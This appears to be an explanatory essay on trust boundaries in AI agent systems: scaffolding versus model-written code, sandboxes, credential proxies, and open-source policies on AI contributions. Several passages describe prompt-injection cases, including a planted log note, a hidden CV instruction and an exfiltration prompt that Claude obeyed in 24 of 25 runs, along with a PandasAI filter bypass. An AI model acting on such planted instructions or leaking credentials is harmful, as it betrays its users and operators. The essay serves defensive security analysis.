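# Should AI agent deployments trust human-written scaffolding more than model-written code?

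## What scaffolding is, and what it means to trust code

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it search files, send messages, run programs, query a database or act in other ways. The model takes in text and produces text. Everything else happens in the software around it, which engineers call scaffolding, the harness or glue code. Scaffolding builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, holds its credentials and enforces its limits.

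"Scaffolding" and "harness" don't have settled meanings. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and carries out its requests. It also notes that in products such as Claude Code, "harness" means everything except the model. This broader sense is more useful for security, because a leaked password does the same damage whether the scaffolding or the loop leaked it.

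Common security advice is to give the scaffolding the passwords and confine any code the model writes while it works. This does not clearly separate human-written code from model-written code, partly because models now write scaffolding too.

### One request, from message to reply

Ubl and Arora (2026), writing for the cloud-hosting company Vercel, divide an agentic system into four parts in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*. They mention a customer-support agent that writes and runs SQL, the standard language for querying databases, to look up account data. Suppose an online shop runs such an agent, and a customer complains that the shop charged her twice in October.

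Her message reaches the scaffolding first. The scaffolding identifies her from her login, say as customer 8812. It builds a prompt from the shop's instructions, a description of the available tools, the names of the relevant tables and columns, and her complaint. The database password stays in the scaffolding's configuration. Ubl and Arora describe this as a need-to-know rule, under which a model can use a tool that executes SQL without having access to the database credentials.

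The prompt then goes to the model, which answers with a request to use a tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer guide to the company's Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract in which the model "never runs anything on its own". It produces a structured message that names a tool and supplies the arguments, and the developer's application does the rest. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers do it.) Here the argument is a query:

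```sql
SELECT charged_on, amount
FROM charges
WHERE customer_id = 8812
  AND charged_on >= '2026-10-01';
```

So far the query is only text. It doesn't contain the password, and the model doesn't have it. The scaffolding perhaps checks the query, then uses the password to connect to the database and submits the query. The database verifies the password, checks what that account may read, and returns rows. The scaffolding adds the rows, but not the password, to the conversation and calls the model again.

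Several rounds may follow. In the SQL-agent tutorial from LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, the agent lists the tables, picks the relevant ones, writes a query, asks a model to check it for common mistakes and runs it. If the database returns an error, the model gets the error text and tries again. Eventually the model writes an answer for the customer and the scaffolding delivers it.

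The scaffolding therefore holds the password at every step and shows it only to the database. But the query runs with all the permissions the password grants. If the shop's database account can read every customer's charges, only the line `WHERE customer_id = 8812`, which the model wrote, keeps other customers' records out of the reply. Ubl and Arora recommend a tool that the scaffolding has already restricted to one customer's data over one that accepts a customer number from the model. LangChain tells developers to give the agent only the database permissions it needs, and adds that this reduces the risk but does not remove it. It also labels the database tools in its own tutorial as demonstrations unfit for production.

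### Run-time code, merged AI code and code a person wrote

The query is an example of run-time code, which a model writes and executes while the agent is in use, usually without anyone reading it first. Run-time code often includes more than queries. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a typical SQL agent that also has a Python interpreter and revises and reruns both its queries and its Python until it judges the results sufficient. The shop's agent might write ten lines of Python to find a duplicate charge.

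If those ten lines run in the same process as the scaffolding, they can read everything it can, including the password. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. Vercel's version starts a fresh virtual machine for each program and destroys it afterwards. Ubl and Arora write that most agents today run generated code with full access to secrets and no such isolation. They give no count, and Vercel sells sandboxes, so "most" should be discounted a little.

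A sandbox of that sort does not confine the query, which has to run inside the database to be useful, so the database's own permissions must confine it instead. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, accordingly prescribes read-only execution and validation for generated SQL and a sandbox for generated Python.

Merged AI code has a different history. Suppose an engineer at the shop asks a coding model for a function that inspects each query before the scaffolding submits it. The engineer reads the result, the project's tests pass, a colleague approves it, and the shop releases it with everything else. A model wrote the function, possibly the same model that writes the queries, but the function went through the project's normal process, so it is now part of the scaffolding and runs in the same place as the password. Projects differ in how much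 they scrutinize code, and some merge code that nobody has read closely.

Merging gives reviewers a fixed text and some time to examine it, which they don't get with run-time code. Microsoft's *Considering NL2SQL?* (2026) points out that a team can test example queries but not every query the model might produce, and that the same question may yield a different query tomorrow. Microsoft also doubts the value of asking users to approve each query, since they would have to be experts in both the data and the query language, and tired users approve mistakes. The post goes on to promote a Microsoft product that keeps the model from writing SQL, but the observation about testing doesn't depend on the product.

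The remaining kind is the most familiar. An engineer wrote the module that opens the database connection by hand years ago, and it has hardly changed since. People who speak of "trusting the scaffolding" probably mean code like this. But "scaffolding" refers to a place in the system, and either a human or a model can write the code that goes there. LangChain's *Better Harness* describes a system that automatically improves the company's own harness, using test results as its signal at each step and human review as a second check, so that harness is only partly human-written.

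### Trusted and trustworthy

Computer security uses the word "trust" differently from ordinary speech, where trusting something means thinking well of it. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, under which a trusted component is "one whose failure can break the security policy", while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Anderson gives the example of an NSA employee who is seen in an airport toilet selling secret key material to a foreign diplomat, and calls the employee "trusted but not trustworthy".

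Calling a component trusted, in this sense, describes the power it has, whether or not it merits that trust. Calling it trustworthy means, in practice, that there is evidence it will behave as intended, since hardly anyone can show that a piece of ordinary software will never fail. Tests are one source of that evidence. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* urges developers to run unit and integration tests on an agent's harness, as they would on any standard software, which can make a trusted component more trustworthy.

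The trusted parts of a system are together called its trusted computing base. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. Red Hat's *What is a Trusted Computing Base?* (2021) suggests that "Powerful Computing Base" would have been a more accurate name. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) distinguishes the small amount of software and hardware that security depends on from a much larger amount that can misbehave without harming security. Keeping the TCB small therefore reduces how much has to be correct for the system to be secure.

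They add that failures outside the base can still cause trouble, so the system should be "fail-secure": such a failure may make the system wrongly refuse access, but never wrongly grant it.

In the shop, the trusted computing base includes the scaffolding that handles the password, the libraries that scaffolding loads, the database engine with its permission settings, and the operating systems underneath. Whether it also includes the model depends on what the database account can read. If the account can read only customer 8812's rows during her conversation, a query for anyone else's rows returns nothing or an error, and the system has failed securely. If the account can read every customer's rows, the shop's security depends on the model writing the right `WHERE` clause, so the model is part of the trusted computing base, whether or not anyone intended it.

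Code can also fail without breaching security. A query can stay within its permissions but join the wrong tables and produce a false account of the customer's charges, which the agent then confidently passes on. Confining the code doesn't prevent such errors. Microsoft's post treats them as a worse danger than a deleted table, because a deleted table at least gets noticed.

Security professionals use three labels to describe flaws found in trusted components. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one flaw in one piece of software. CVE-2023-29374, for example, is a flaw in a LangChain component for arithmetic that allowed attackers to execute arbitrary code. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a type of weakness, such as CWE-441, the "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without the privilege can get to act on their behalf. CVSS (the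 Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) lists the LangChain flaw at 9.8, which counts as critical. The score reflects how serious a successful attack would be, not how likely an attack is. None of the three labels records who or what wrote the faulty code.

Zhang and colleagues, who built a scanner for faults in agent software, argue that many security failures in agents come from the surrounding software and not from the model alone. Examples include tools that pass unchecked input to dangerous operations, credentials left in configuration files, and permissions far wider than the task needs. If they are right, scaffolding is fairly often trusted when it isn't trustworthy.

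### Three questions inside "trust human code more"

The claim that a deployment should trust human code more could be about at least three things: who wrote the code, whether outsiders could influence it as it was being written, or what it may do once it runs. These are easy to confuse because they usually occur together, but they are separate questions with separate answers.

Outsiders can influence what a program does without writing any of its code. The classic example is SQL injection, a flaw in conventional software that long predates language models. If a programmer writes code that inserts whatever a visitor types into a web form directly into a database query, a visitor can type something that changes what the query does, even though a human wrote the code. The remedy is a parameterised query, which makes the database treat the visitor's text purely as data.

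In prompt injection, the counterpart for models, an attacker places text where a model will read it to make the model act on the attacker's behalf. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction telling the model that scores it to approve the application. He argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that this weakness has no fix equivalent to the parameterised query. A database engine can keep instructions apart from data, but a language model receives both as one stream of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next one. Developers may therefore never eliminate the weakness, and the sensible course is to limit what the model can do when an attack succeeds.

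The attacker doesn't have to be the person in the conversation. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) describes an agent, asked to summarise products, that reads a malicious product description from the database and deletes a table. In the shop, the agent may read anything a customer has entered, such as a delivery note or a review, while later helping somebody else.

We can now ask all three questions about each part of the support agent. The parts include an open-source library that the scaffolding uses to connect to the database, since the library runs with the scaffolding's privileges.

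| Component | Who wrote it? | Could outsiders influence it as it was written? | What may it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database connection module | The shop's engineer | Hardly, unless they deceived the engineer | Read and use the password |
| Query checker (merged AI code) | A coding model; an engineer approved it | Yes, if the model read outside text such as web pages or bug reports; reviewers had a chance to notice | Pass or block queries, with the password in reach |
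| Open-source library | People outside the shop, perhaps with a model's help | Yes, since outsiders wrote it | Whatever the scaffolding may do |
| SQL query (run-time code) | The model, mid-conversation | Yes, through the customer's message and stored text | Whatever the database account may do |
| Python script (run-time code) | The model, mid-conversation | Yes, by the same routes | Whatever the sandbox permits; without one, whatever the scaffolding may do |

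The query checker and the SQL query may have the same author, but they differ in both of the other columns. If the model were replaced by a clerk who typed whatever query a caller dictated over the telephone, the author would be a person, but the shop should be no more willing to give the clerk an account that can read everything.

Some rules deliberately connect the columns. David C quotes one from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party should have its privileges reduced to those of that party. Permissions then depend on whose information may have influenced the code, regardless of who wrote it. For example, a query that the model writes in answer to customer 8812 may read only what she could see on her account page.

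There are three positions on which code to trust. Role-based trust grants privileges according to a component's place in the system, so it trusts scaffolding and confines run-time code. Author-based trust applies different rules depending on whether a person or a model wrote the code. A single trust model applies the same tests and limits to all code, regardless of author.

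## The case for trusting the scaffolding and confining what the model writes

Vercel, NVIDIA, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published versions of role-based trust. The most explicit comes from Ubl and Arora, who begin with an agent debugging a fault in a live service. It reads a log file in which an attacker has planted instructions to write a diagnostic script, disguised as a maintenance note. The agent writes and runs the script, which sends the machine's login keys to a stranger's server. The script can do this without a bug because it has the same access as the software that ran it.

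Ubl and Arora distinguish four actors: the agent, its secrets, the programs it generates, and the filesystem, by which they mean the whole laptop, server or cluster underneath. The harness, their word for the scaffolding, surrounds the agent, but they trust it more than the agent. Developers build and deploy a harness through a standard software process, so a company can trust it "the same way you'd trust any backend service". The agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, and the programs it generates can do anything their language permits. The harness may therefore hold the secrets and use them on the agent's behalf, but generated programs should have no direct access to them.

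### Four architectures, from weakest to strongest

In the weakest arrangement, everything shares one security context, as when the shop's Python script runs alongside the scaffolding and its password. The harness may prompt someone to confirm an action before it runs, but nothing limits the action once it starts. Ubl and Arora note that the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor come with sandboxes, but that these are often off by default.

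A team can improve on this without rearranging its system by adding a secret injection proxy. The proxy sits outside the shared context, intercepts outgoing network requests, and attaches a credential only when a request is going to the intended destination. The shop's script could then look up a charge with the payment company without holding the payment key, so it couldn't send the key somewhere else. The script can still misuse the key while it runs. For example, if the key also allows refunds, an attacker who has influenced the script can make it issue them. The script and the harness also still share everything except the keys.

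Putting the harness and the generated code in one sandbox protects the company's other systems from a bad script, but the script can still steal from the harness.

The next architecture therefore runs the harness and the generated code on separate machines, usually virtual ones. The secrets stay with the harness, and the generated code has its own filesystem and no route to them. Vercel's agent framework, eve, works this way. In an example from eve's *Security Model*, the model calls a tool that charges a customer's card. The tool's code runs on the harness's machine, reads the payment key, contacts the payment company and returns only a message that the charge succeeded. A generated program that needs to log in somewhere itself is still a problem, because it has no credentials and could leak any that the team gives it.

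The strongest architecture, which Ubl and Arora recommend for production, combines separate machines with the injection proxy. Generated programs can then use a credential but can't read it, and they can't reach the harness's own secrets. A program can still misuse a credential during its run, and the design doesn't by itself restrict where else the program can connect.

Vercel returned to network connections six months later, when Tuttle (2026) argued in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that isolation without control of outgoing traffic "contains the process, not its consequences". A program with open internet access can send out any data it can read, even if it never escapes its virtual machine. Vercel's firewall lets customers restrict a sandbox to approved destinations, but the default is unrestricted access to the public internet, according to Vercel's *Sandbox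 firewall* documentation.

Vercel's firewall also can't inject credentials into connections to Postgres, a common database. If the shop uses Postgres, its Python script can't log in to the database directly unless the shop puts the password in the sandbox. The harness can submit the queries instead, which keeps the password out of the sandbox, but then only the database account's permissions limit what the queries can do.

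### Why inspecting the code isn't enough

Attackers can get past checks that are meant to stop unsafe generated code from running. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes an example in PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python and executes it. PandasAI's developers had included filters against dangerous operations. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, got past the filters through functions in other libraries that the approved libraries had imported.

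The team reported the flaw in June 2024, and the maintainers released a fix in July. In November the team showed them that attackers could still bypass the filters. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2024-12366 in February 2025. The maintainers have since added a check that uses a language model and an extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA thinks attackers can bypass the check too, and prefers the container because it limits the damage whatever the code does.

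NVIDIA concludes that developers should treat AI-generated code as untrusted by default, as they do user input, because the model follows instructions from untrusted input. That makes its code untrusted too, however well it programs. But the rule is worded more broadly than this reason supports. It would cover a function that a model wrote last year and a team has since reviewed, while NVIDIA's argument concerns code that an application runs as soon as the model writes it.

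### How much of the scaffolding has to be trusted

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* recounts that the company's hosted agent service ran the harness and Claude's generated code in one container, along with credentials, before the company separated them. Under the original design, an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment to get the credentials. Narrower credentials would have reduced the damage, but the engineers observed that this approach relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited credential, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Instead, they put the credentials where neither the harness nor the sandbox running Claude's code could reach them. When Claude uses an outside tool, a dedicated proxy fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call.

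Anthropic's customer guide, *Securely deploying AI agents*, differs from Vercel's advice on where the harness belongs. It places Claude Code, including its harness, inside the isolation boundary. A proxy outside the boundary holds the credentials, enforces a list of permitted destinations and logs requests. In one configuration, the container has no network connection except a channel to that proxy. The guide also recommends giving the agent only the directories it needs, preferably read-only, and warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose passwords in configuration files. Anthropic doesn't recommend all of these measures for every deployment, because a developer's laptop has different requirements from a service that handles many customers' data.

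Vercel's design makes the whole harness part of the trusted computing base, at least for secrets. Under Anthropic's guidance, customers trust a much smaller program, which is attractive, but confining the harness has a drawback. In *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, Harrison Chase (2026), the chief executive of LangChain, quotes Nuno Campos of Witan Labs on the problem. If the entire agent is inside the sandbox, no part of it can have more privileges than the code the model writes. If the agent has a tool for fetching web pages, for example, every generated program has the same unlimited ability to fetch them. If only the generated code is inside, developers can give a tool wider access than they would give a script. This is probably the best practical argument for role-based trust, because some part of the system has to be able to do the sensitive work, and it should not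 be code the model has just written.

OpenAI agrees with Vercel. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) advises developers to assume that attackers will attempt prompt injection, and to keep credentials out of environments where model-generated code runs. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes a harness inside the sandbox as convenient for prototypes.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes two designs for Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. The first ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, so no process outside had the authority to grant it an exception. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop outside the virtual machine, left code execution inside, and judged the effect on security to be minimal.

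Several of these companies profit from their advice. Vercel charges $0.128 per hour of active processor time for its sandboxes, plus memory. LangChain announced a competing product in *Introducing LangSmith Sandboxes*. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists hosted agents with sandboxes at $0.08 per session-hour on top of model use, although Anthropic gives away the sandbox software it built for Claude Code. NVIDIA's post recommends the company's own NeMo tools, and OpenAI's kit connects to seven outside sandbox providers, including Vercel.

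This is a reason to check the argument rather than dismiss it. Anthropic's account of Claude is more persuasive than most because much of it concerns failures in its own products. Willison (2026) praises the account and complains that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them.

### Does anyone read run-time code, and can attackers influence it?

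The case for role-based trust is that scaffolding goes through review before release and stays fixed while it runs, whereas the model writes new code on each run, which nobody reads and attackers can influence through prompt injection.

People do read some run-time code, since coding agents commonly ask the user to approve each command. But users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). For the same article, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

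The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose company's systems are at stake. Even so, their approvals hardly counted as review. Anthropic now offers an automated classifier that approves or blocks each action in place of the user, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It still let through about one in nine, and Anthropic describes it as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

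Models have become much harder to fool with prompt injection. On one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over a hundred attempts. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against newer models. With the classifier on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded in a comparable mode and 19.03% in a mode with full access.

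Zero successful attacks in 720 attempts is a very good result. But even if we treat the attempts as independent, the true success rate could still be around 0.4%, and an attacker may be able to try thousands of times.

Some attacks also look like ordinary requests from the user. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with an instruction to send the contents of a credentials file to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from Claude's own user, defences that check for departures from the user's wishes could not catch it. Anthropic remarked that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same, and concluded that only limits on the environment would have helped.

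So the premise still holds, at least for now. Confinement is useful because it doesn't depend on whether the success rate is 20% or 0.1%.

### Is the scaffolding fixed, and is it safe from attackers?

The scaffolding's code usually stays fixed during a run, but the scaffolding also loads material that can change. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, coding agents pick up settings and instructions from files in the folder they are working in. These can include hooks, which are commands that run automatically when some event occurs. Hooks often run outside the sandbox. If the agent can edit these files, something the model writes during a run can become part of the scaffolding. NVIDIA therefore says that only a person editing by hand should be able to change configuration files, and that the software shouldn't give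 users the option to approve a change by the agent. Anthropic notes that the behaviour of tools hosted by another company can also change at any point after a customer has approved them.

Scaffolding also processes hostile data. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code acted on material from a project folder before asking the user whether to trust the folder. In the most direct case, starting Claude Code in a copied project could run a command in the project's settings. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it reads or executes project settings.

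In another case, data escaped from Claude Cowork even though the sandbox worked as designed. A proxy that Anthropic had written allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to function. Instructions in a malicious file led Claude to upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. The proxy now passes only requests that carry the session's own token.

Anthropic's engineers report that across their products the standard isolation software held, while the pieces they had built around it failed. Researchers have found flaws in Vercel's and other vendors' scaffolding too. These flaws make Ubl and Arora's comparison of a harness to a backend service less reassuring than it sounds, but they don't refute it, since attackers often target backend services through their inputs too. The advantage of a backend service is that engineers can find the faulty lines,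 correct them and release the fix to everyone, which they can't do for a model-written script that existed for four seconds on one customer's machine and will be different next time.

### When a coding agent writes the next release

The most doubtful premise is that scaffolding goes through review, because coding agents now write some of it. These agents read much the same sort of untrusted text as the shop's support agent does. NVIDIA's list includes malicious repositories, pull requests (proposed changes that await approval), records of past changes, instruction files and responses from tools. An attacker could plant text in a public bug report that leads a coding agent to write a weaker version of the shop's query checker.

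A sandbox around the coding agent wouldn't prevent this. It can stop the agent from stealing the engineer's keys, but the engineer wants to take the new query checker out of the sandbox, and once the shop releases it, it runs in the same environment as the database password. NVIDIA's guidance on sandboxing explicitly leaves inaccurate or manipulated output to users. Merged AI code is therefore open to the same kind of influence as code written at run time, though the influence happens earlier.

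The natural reply is that the coding agent's work is reviewed and tested before it reaches production. An attacker who influences a query at run time needs to fool only the model, but one who wants to get a weakness into the query checker must also get it past the project's tests and a colleague who can spend an afternoon reviewing it. Companies that let agents run unattended seem to keep human review. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, agents work without asking for approval of each command, and engineers then review the finished pull requests. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses the classifier for all his coding, but goes back to checking by hand when Claude reviews a pull request for him. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

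Some evidence also indicates that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans when asked to approve them, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Users may reject a plan just because they dislike it, so these rates don't measure how well people spot danger. But they suggest that the poor result for approval requests doesn't necessarily apply to pull requests.

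The reply is a good one for projects whose reviewers read changes carefully, but projects that merge whatever passes the tests can't really use it. Anthropic reports that its merges per day have grown more than tenfold, and that business customers who use the classifier ship about 25% more pull requests. If the number of reviewers hasn't grown to match, each change gets less attention, or a model does the reviewing. These figures don't measure how often a reviewer would catch a weakness that an attacker had arranged.

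The same is true whoever wrote the code, because none of the premises requires a human author. Suppose a model wrote the shop's query checker, two engineers studied and tested it, and it has run unchanged for a year. The argument supports giving the password to that checker rather than to a script that a person typed five minutes ago at a stranger's request. The prompt that the Anthropic employee pasted came from a person, and it was still right to confine what followed. The argument establishes a difference in exposure and review. Attackers can influence run-time code until it executes, and nobody has a proper chance to examine it first. Scaffolding loses most of that advantage if an agent that has been reading public bug reports writes it and a team merges it unread, even if a person's name is on the commit.

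## The case for stricter rules on AI-written code, and whether authorship can be known

Role-based trust has no special rule for merged AI code such as the shop's query checker. Author-based trust would hold the checker to a stricter standard because a model wrote it. The shop might ban model-written code from its scaffolding, or accept it only if the engineer discloses that a model wrote it and a senior colleague approves it.

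There is a decent security argument for stricter rules on AI-written code. Someone who writes a function by hand has to think about each line at least once, but someone who asks a model for it may not. In *docs/devel*, a proposal to change the contribution rules of the open-source emulator QEMU, Bonzini (2026) warns that a reviewer "can no longer assume that the submitter has reasoned through every line". Hanqing Zhao, a researcher quoted in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, says that models tend to repeat their mistakes, so an attacker who finds one faulty pattern can search for it across thousands of projects.

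Open-source projects have published many of the rules that treat AI-written code differently. Most of those rules rest on other grounds.

### Bans, and the reasons for them

In April 2024, the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, voted unanimously to forbid any contribution created "with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools" (Górny 2024, *AI policy approved*). The wording covers assistance as well as authorship, so a contributor who wrote a function herself and had a model tidy it would seem to break the rule. The council cited copyright, ethical and quality concerns, and said it could revisit the ban for a tool that raised none of them.

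NetBSD, another open-source operating system, added its rule a month later. Under the policy text in NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), code from a large language model is presumed "tainted", and developers may not commit it without "prior written approval by core", the project's core team. NetBSD already used "tainted" for code whose licence might not let the project distribute it, so the term concerns licensing rather than security. Hackaday's *netbsd bans ai generated code from commits* (2024) explains that models learn from vast amounts of other people's code, so NetBSD could end up with copied code under an incompatible or proprietary licence.

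The rest of NetBSD's guidelines deal largely with quality. Developers may commit only code that they are familiar with and have tested, and they should get a review for anything beyond an obvious fix. These requirements apply to hand-written changes and to any model-written changes that the core team approves.

In 2025, QEMU's developers banned any contribution they believed to include or derive from AI-generated content. They based the ban on the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. There was no consensus on how licences apply to a model's output, so the developers didn't think anyone could credibly certify such code. They discounted the assurances of AI vendors, who have an obvious interest in the answer. Contributors could still use AI for research, analysis or debugging if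 they kept its output out of what they submitted.

The developers also allowed exceptions. In *docs/code-provenance*, Bonzini invited contributors to explain what they wanted to use AI for and to persuade the project that they could credibly certify the result. He added that an exception didn't solve the copyright problem and meant only that the project was comfortable with the contributor's argument.

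In May 2026 Bonzini proposed replacing the ban. He thought the legal question was still open but the risk looked smaller, because projects that accepted AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble. His proposal would allow AI assistance for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes. Core code would stay off-limits unless a maintainer (a developer who decides which changes a project accepts) agreed beforehand.

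Bonzini's main reason for keeping AI out of the code that everything else depends on is copyright, not security. If somebody proves a violation years later, a project can easily throw away a test but not a core component. He also mentions exhausted maintainers. AI makes a patch, or proposed change, easier to produce but no easier to understand and review, and it may even make review harder.

Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions because of low-quality "slop", copyright and licensing, but gives no count. Posch doesn't list security as a reason, although low-quality code can be insecure. A company that cited Gentoo or NetBSD as evidence that AI-written scaffolding is unsafe would be attributing to those projects a conclusion they never reached. Their copyright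 concern would apply equally to an AI-written query checker that had no flaws.

### The Linux kernel's disappearing label

Linux kernel developers chose disclosure instead of a ban. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces their policy to a late 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed that a human must answer for every patch, that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it.

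The result was the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, which came out with Linux 7.0. It asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the name of the AI tool and the version of the model. By September 2026 the Linux kernel required only the letters "LLM". If the shop had followed that version, the message attached to the query checker's commit (a recorded change to the code) might have read:

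```text
Block queries that lack a customer filter

Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Priya Nair <priya@shop.example>
```

The last line certifies the DCO, and only a human may add it. Both lines are ordinary text, so if Priya leaves out the one above her name, the commit looks exactly like one she wrote herself.

The maintainers shortened the label during an argument over whether to keep it at all. Pinchart (2026), in *Documentation*, quotes the kernel developer Jeff Layton, who argued in July for deleting it because not everyone followed the rule, the labels gave AI companies free advertising, and it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information. Christian Brauner, another kernel developer, proposed the shorter label to remove the advertising but keep the disclosure. While circulating that proposal, Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, noted that at least one maintainer was removing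 the labels from patches before applying them. A maintainer could therefore remove an honest contributor's label without the contributor knowing.

On 8 October 2026, at a summit in Prague, the maintainers decided to drop the requirement. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, compared banning AI to banning text editors to prove that people could write a commit message without mistakes. He said he simply expects kernel developers to understand what they are doing.

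Slashdot's title slightly overstates the decision. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post hostile to the decision, quotes a report from the summit that maintainers still want to know how a patch was created, but want this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, rather than in the changelog. Reviewers will therefore have the information during review, but it won't be kept with the code. LPAR complains that when serious defects turn up later, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-written code introduced them. That difficulty matters to anyone who hopes to sort existing code by author.

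The Linux kernel's current document has no section on attribution. It places responsibility on the person who submits the patch, who must review all the AI-generated code in it, make sure that it complies with the licence, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". A few rules still apply only to AI. An assistant that hunts for bugs must try to demonstrate any non-trivial bug it finds, write and test a fix, and state plainly what it couldn't build or test. It must never send anything itself. The stated reason is that maintainers lose too much time to unverified reports and untested fixes. These rules are stricter for AI, but they require evidence that a human contributor could also be asked to supply.

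Shortly after the summit, Torvalds submitted ten patches for which Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation. He had directed the work and run the benchmarks himself. Other developers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events, and raised concerns about how the code frees memory. They probably caught these problems because kernel developers closely read any change to such a delicate part of the system, even one Torvalds had written alone, rather than because he had openly said that he used AI.

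The kernel's developers also use AI to review code. Posch reports that they have a review bot and a budget that lets them run several leading models on each patch. This check applies whether a person or a model wrote the patch.

### Tracing a flaw back to its author

To apply stricter rules to scaffolding it already has, the shop would need to work out from the code's history which parts a model wrote. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* has tried to do this for publicly known security flaws since May 2025. Its name comes from "vibe coding", in which people have a model write software and barely read the result.

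The Vibe Security Radar starts by collecting advisories, which are public notices of security flaws, in bulk from several databases. It then looks for the commit that fixed each flaw, which the advisory often links to. If there is no link, the Radar searches GitHub for commits that mention the flaw's identifier.

Suppose the shop had published its query checker, and somebody reported that it let through queries it should have blocked. The fix might change two lines. The Radar copies the project's history and runs "git blame", a standard command that lists the commit that last changed each line. It runs the command on the faulty lines as they stood before the fix, and the commit listed is the suspected source of the flaw.

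The Radar then checks the suspect commit for signatures of about forty AI coding tools. A signature may be a line crediting the tool as co-author, a bot's email address, a telltale phrase in the commit message, or other data the tool leaves behind. The Radar ignores routine automation, such as bots that update libraries. If it finds a signature, a language model examines the fix to identify the flaw, then judges whether the suspect commit introduced it.

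That final judgement is necessary because git blame shows only who last changed a line. If Priya's coding tool had only renamed a variable in a line that an engineer got wrong in 2019, git blame would still point to the tool's commit. The researchers acknowledge that their language model may get borderline cases wrong.

By 20 March 2026 the Radar had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Georgia Tech rates 14 of them critical and 25 high. Four days later the count was 78 among 46,831.

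Zhao, who founded the project, told The Register to treat the cases as a lower bound and not as a ratio, so they don't show that AI causes about one flaw in 600. The researchers couldn't detect AI involvement in the remaining advisories. One large reason, according to the lab's page, is that only 24% of the scanned advisories came with a fix, so the Radar had no repair to trace back from for roughly 35,600 of the 46,831. The 78 cases make up about 0.7% of the other 11,200 or so, and even that share includes only commits whose signatures survived.

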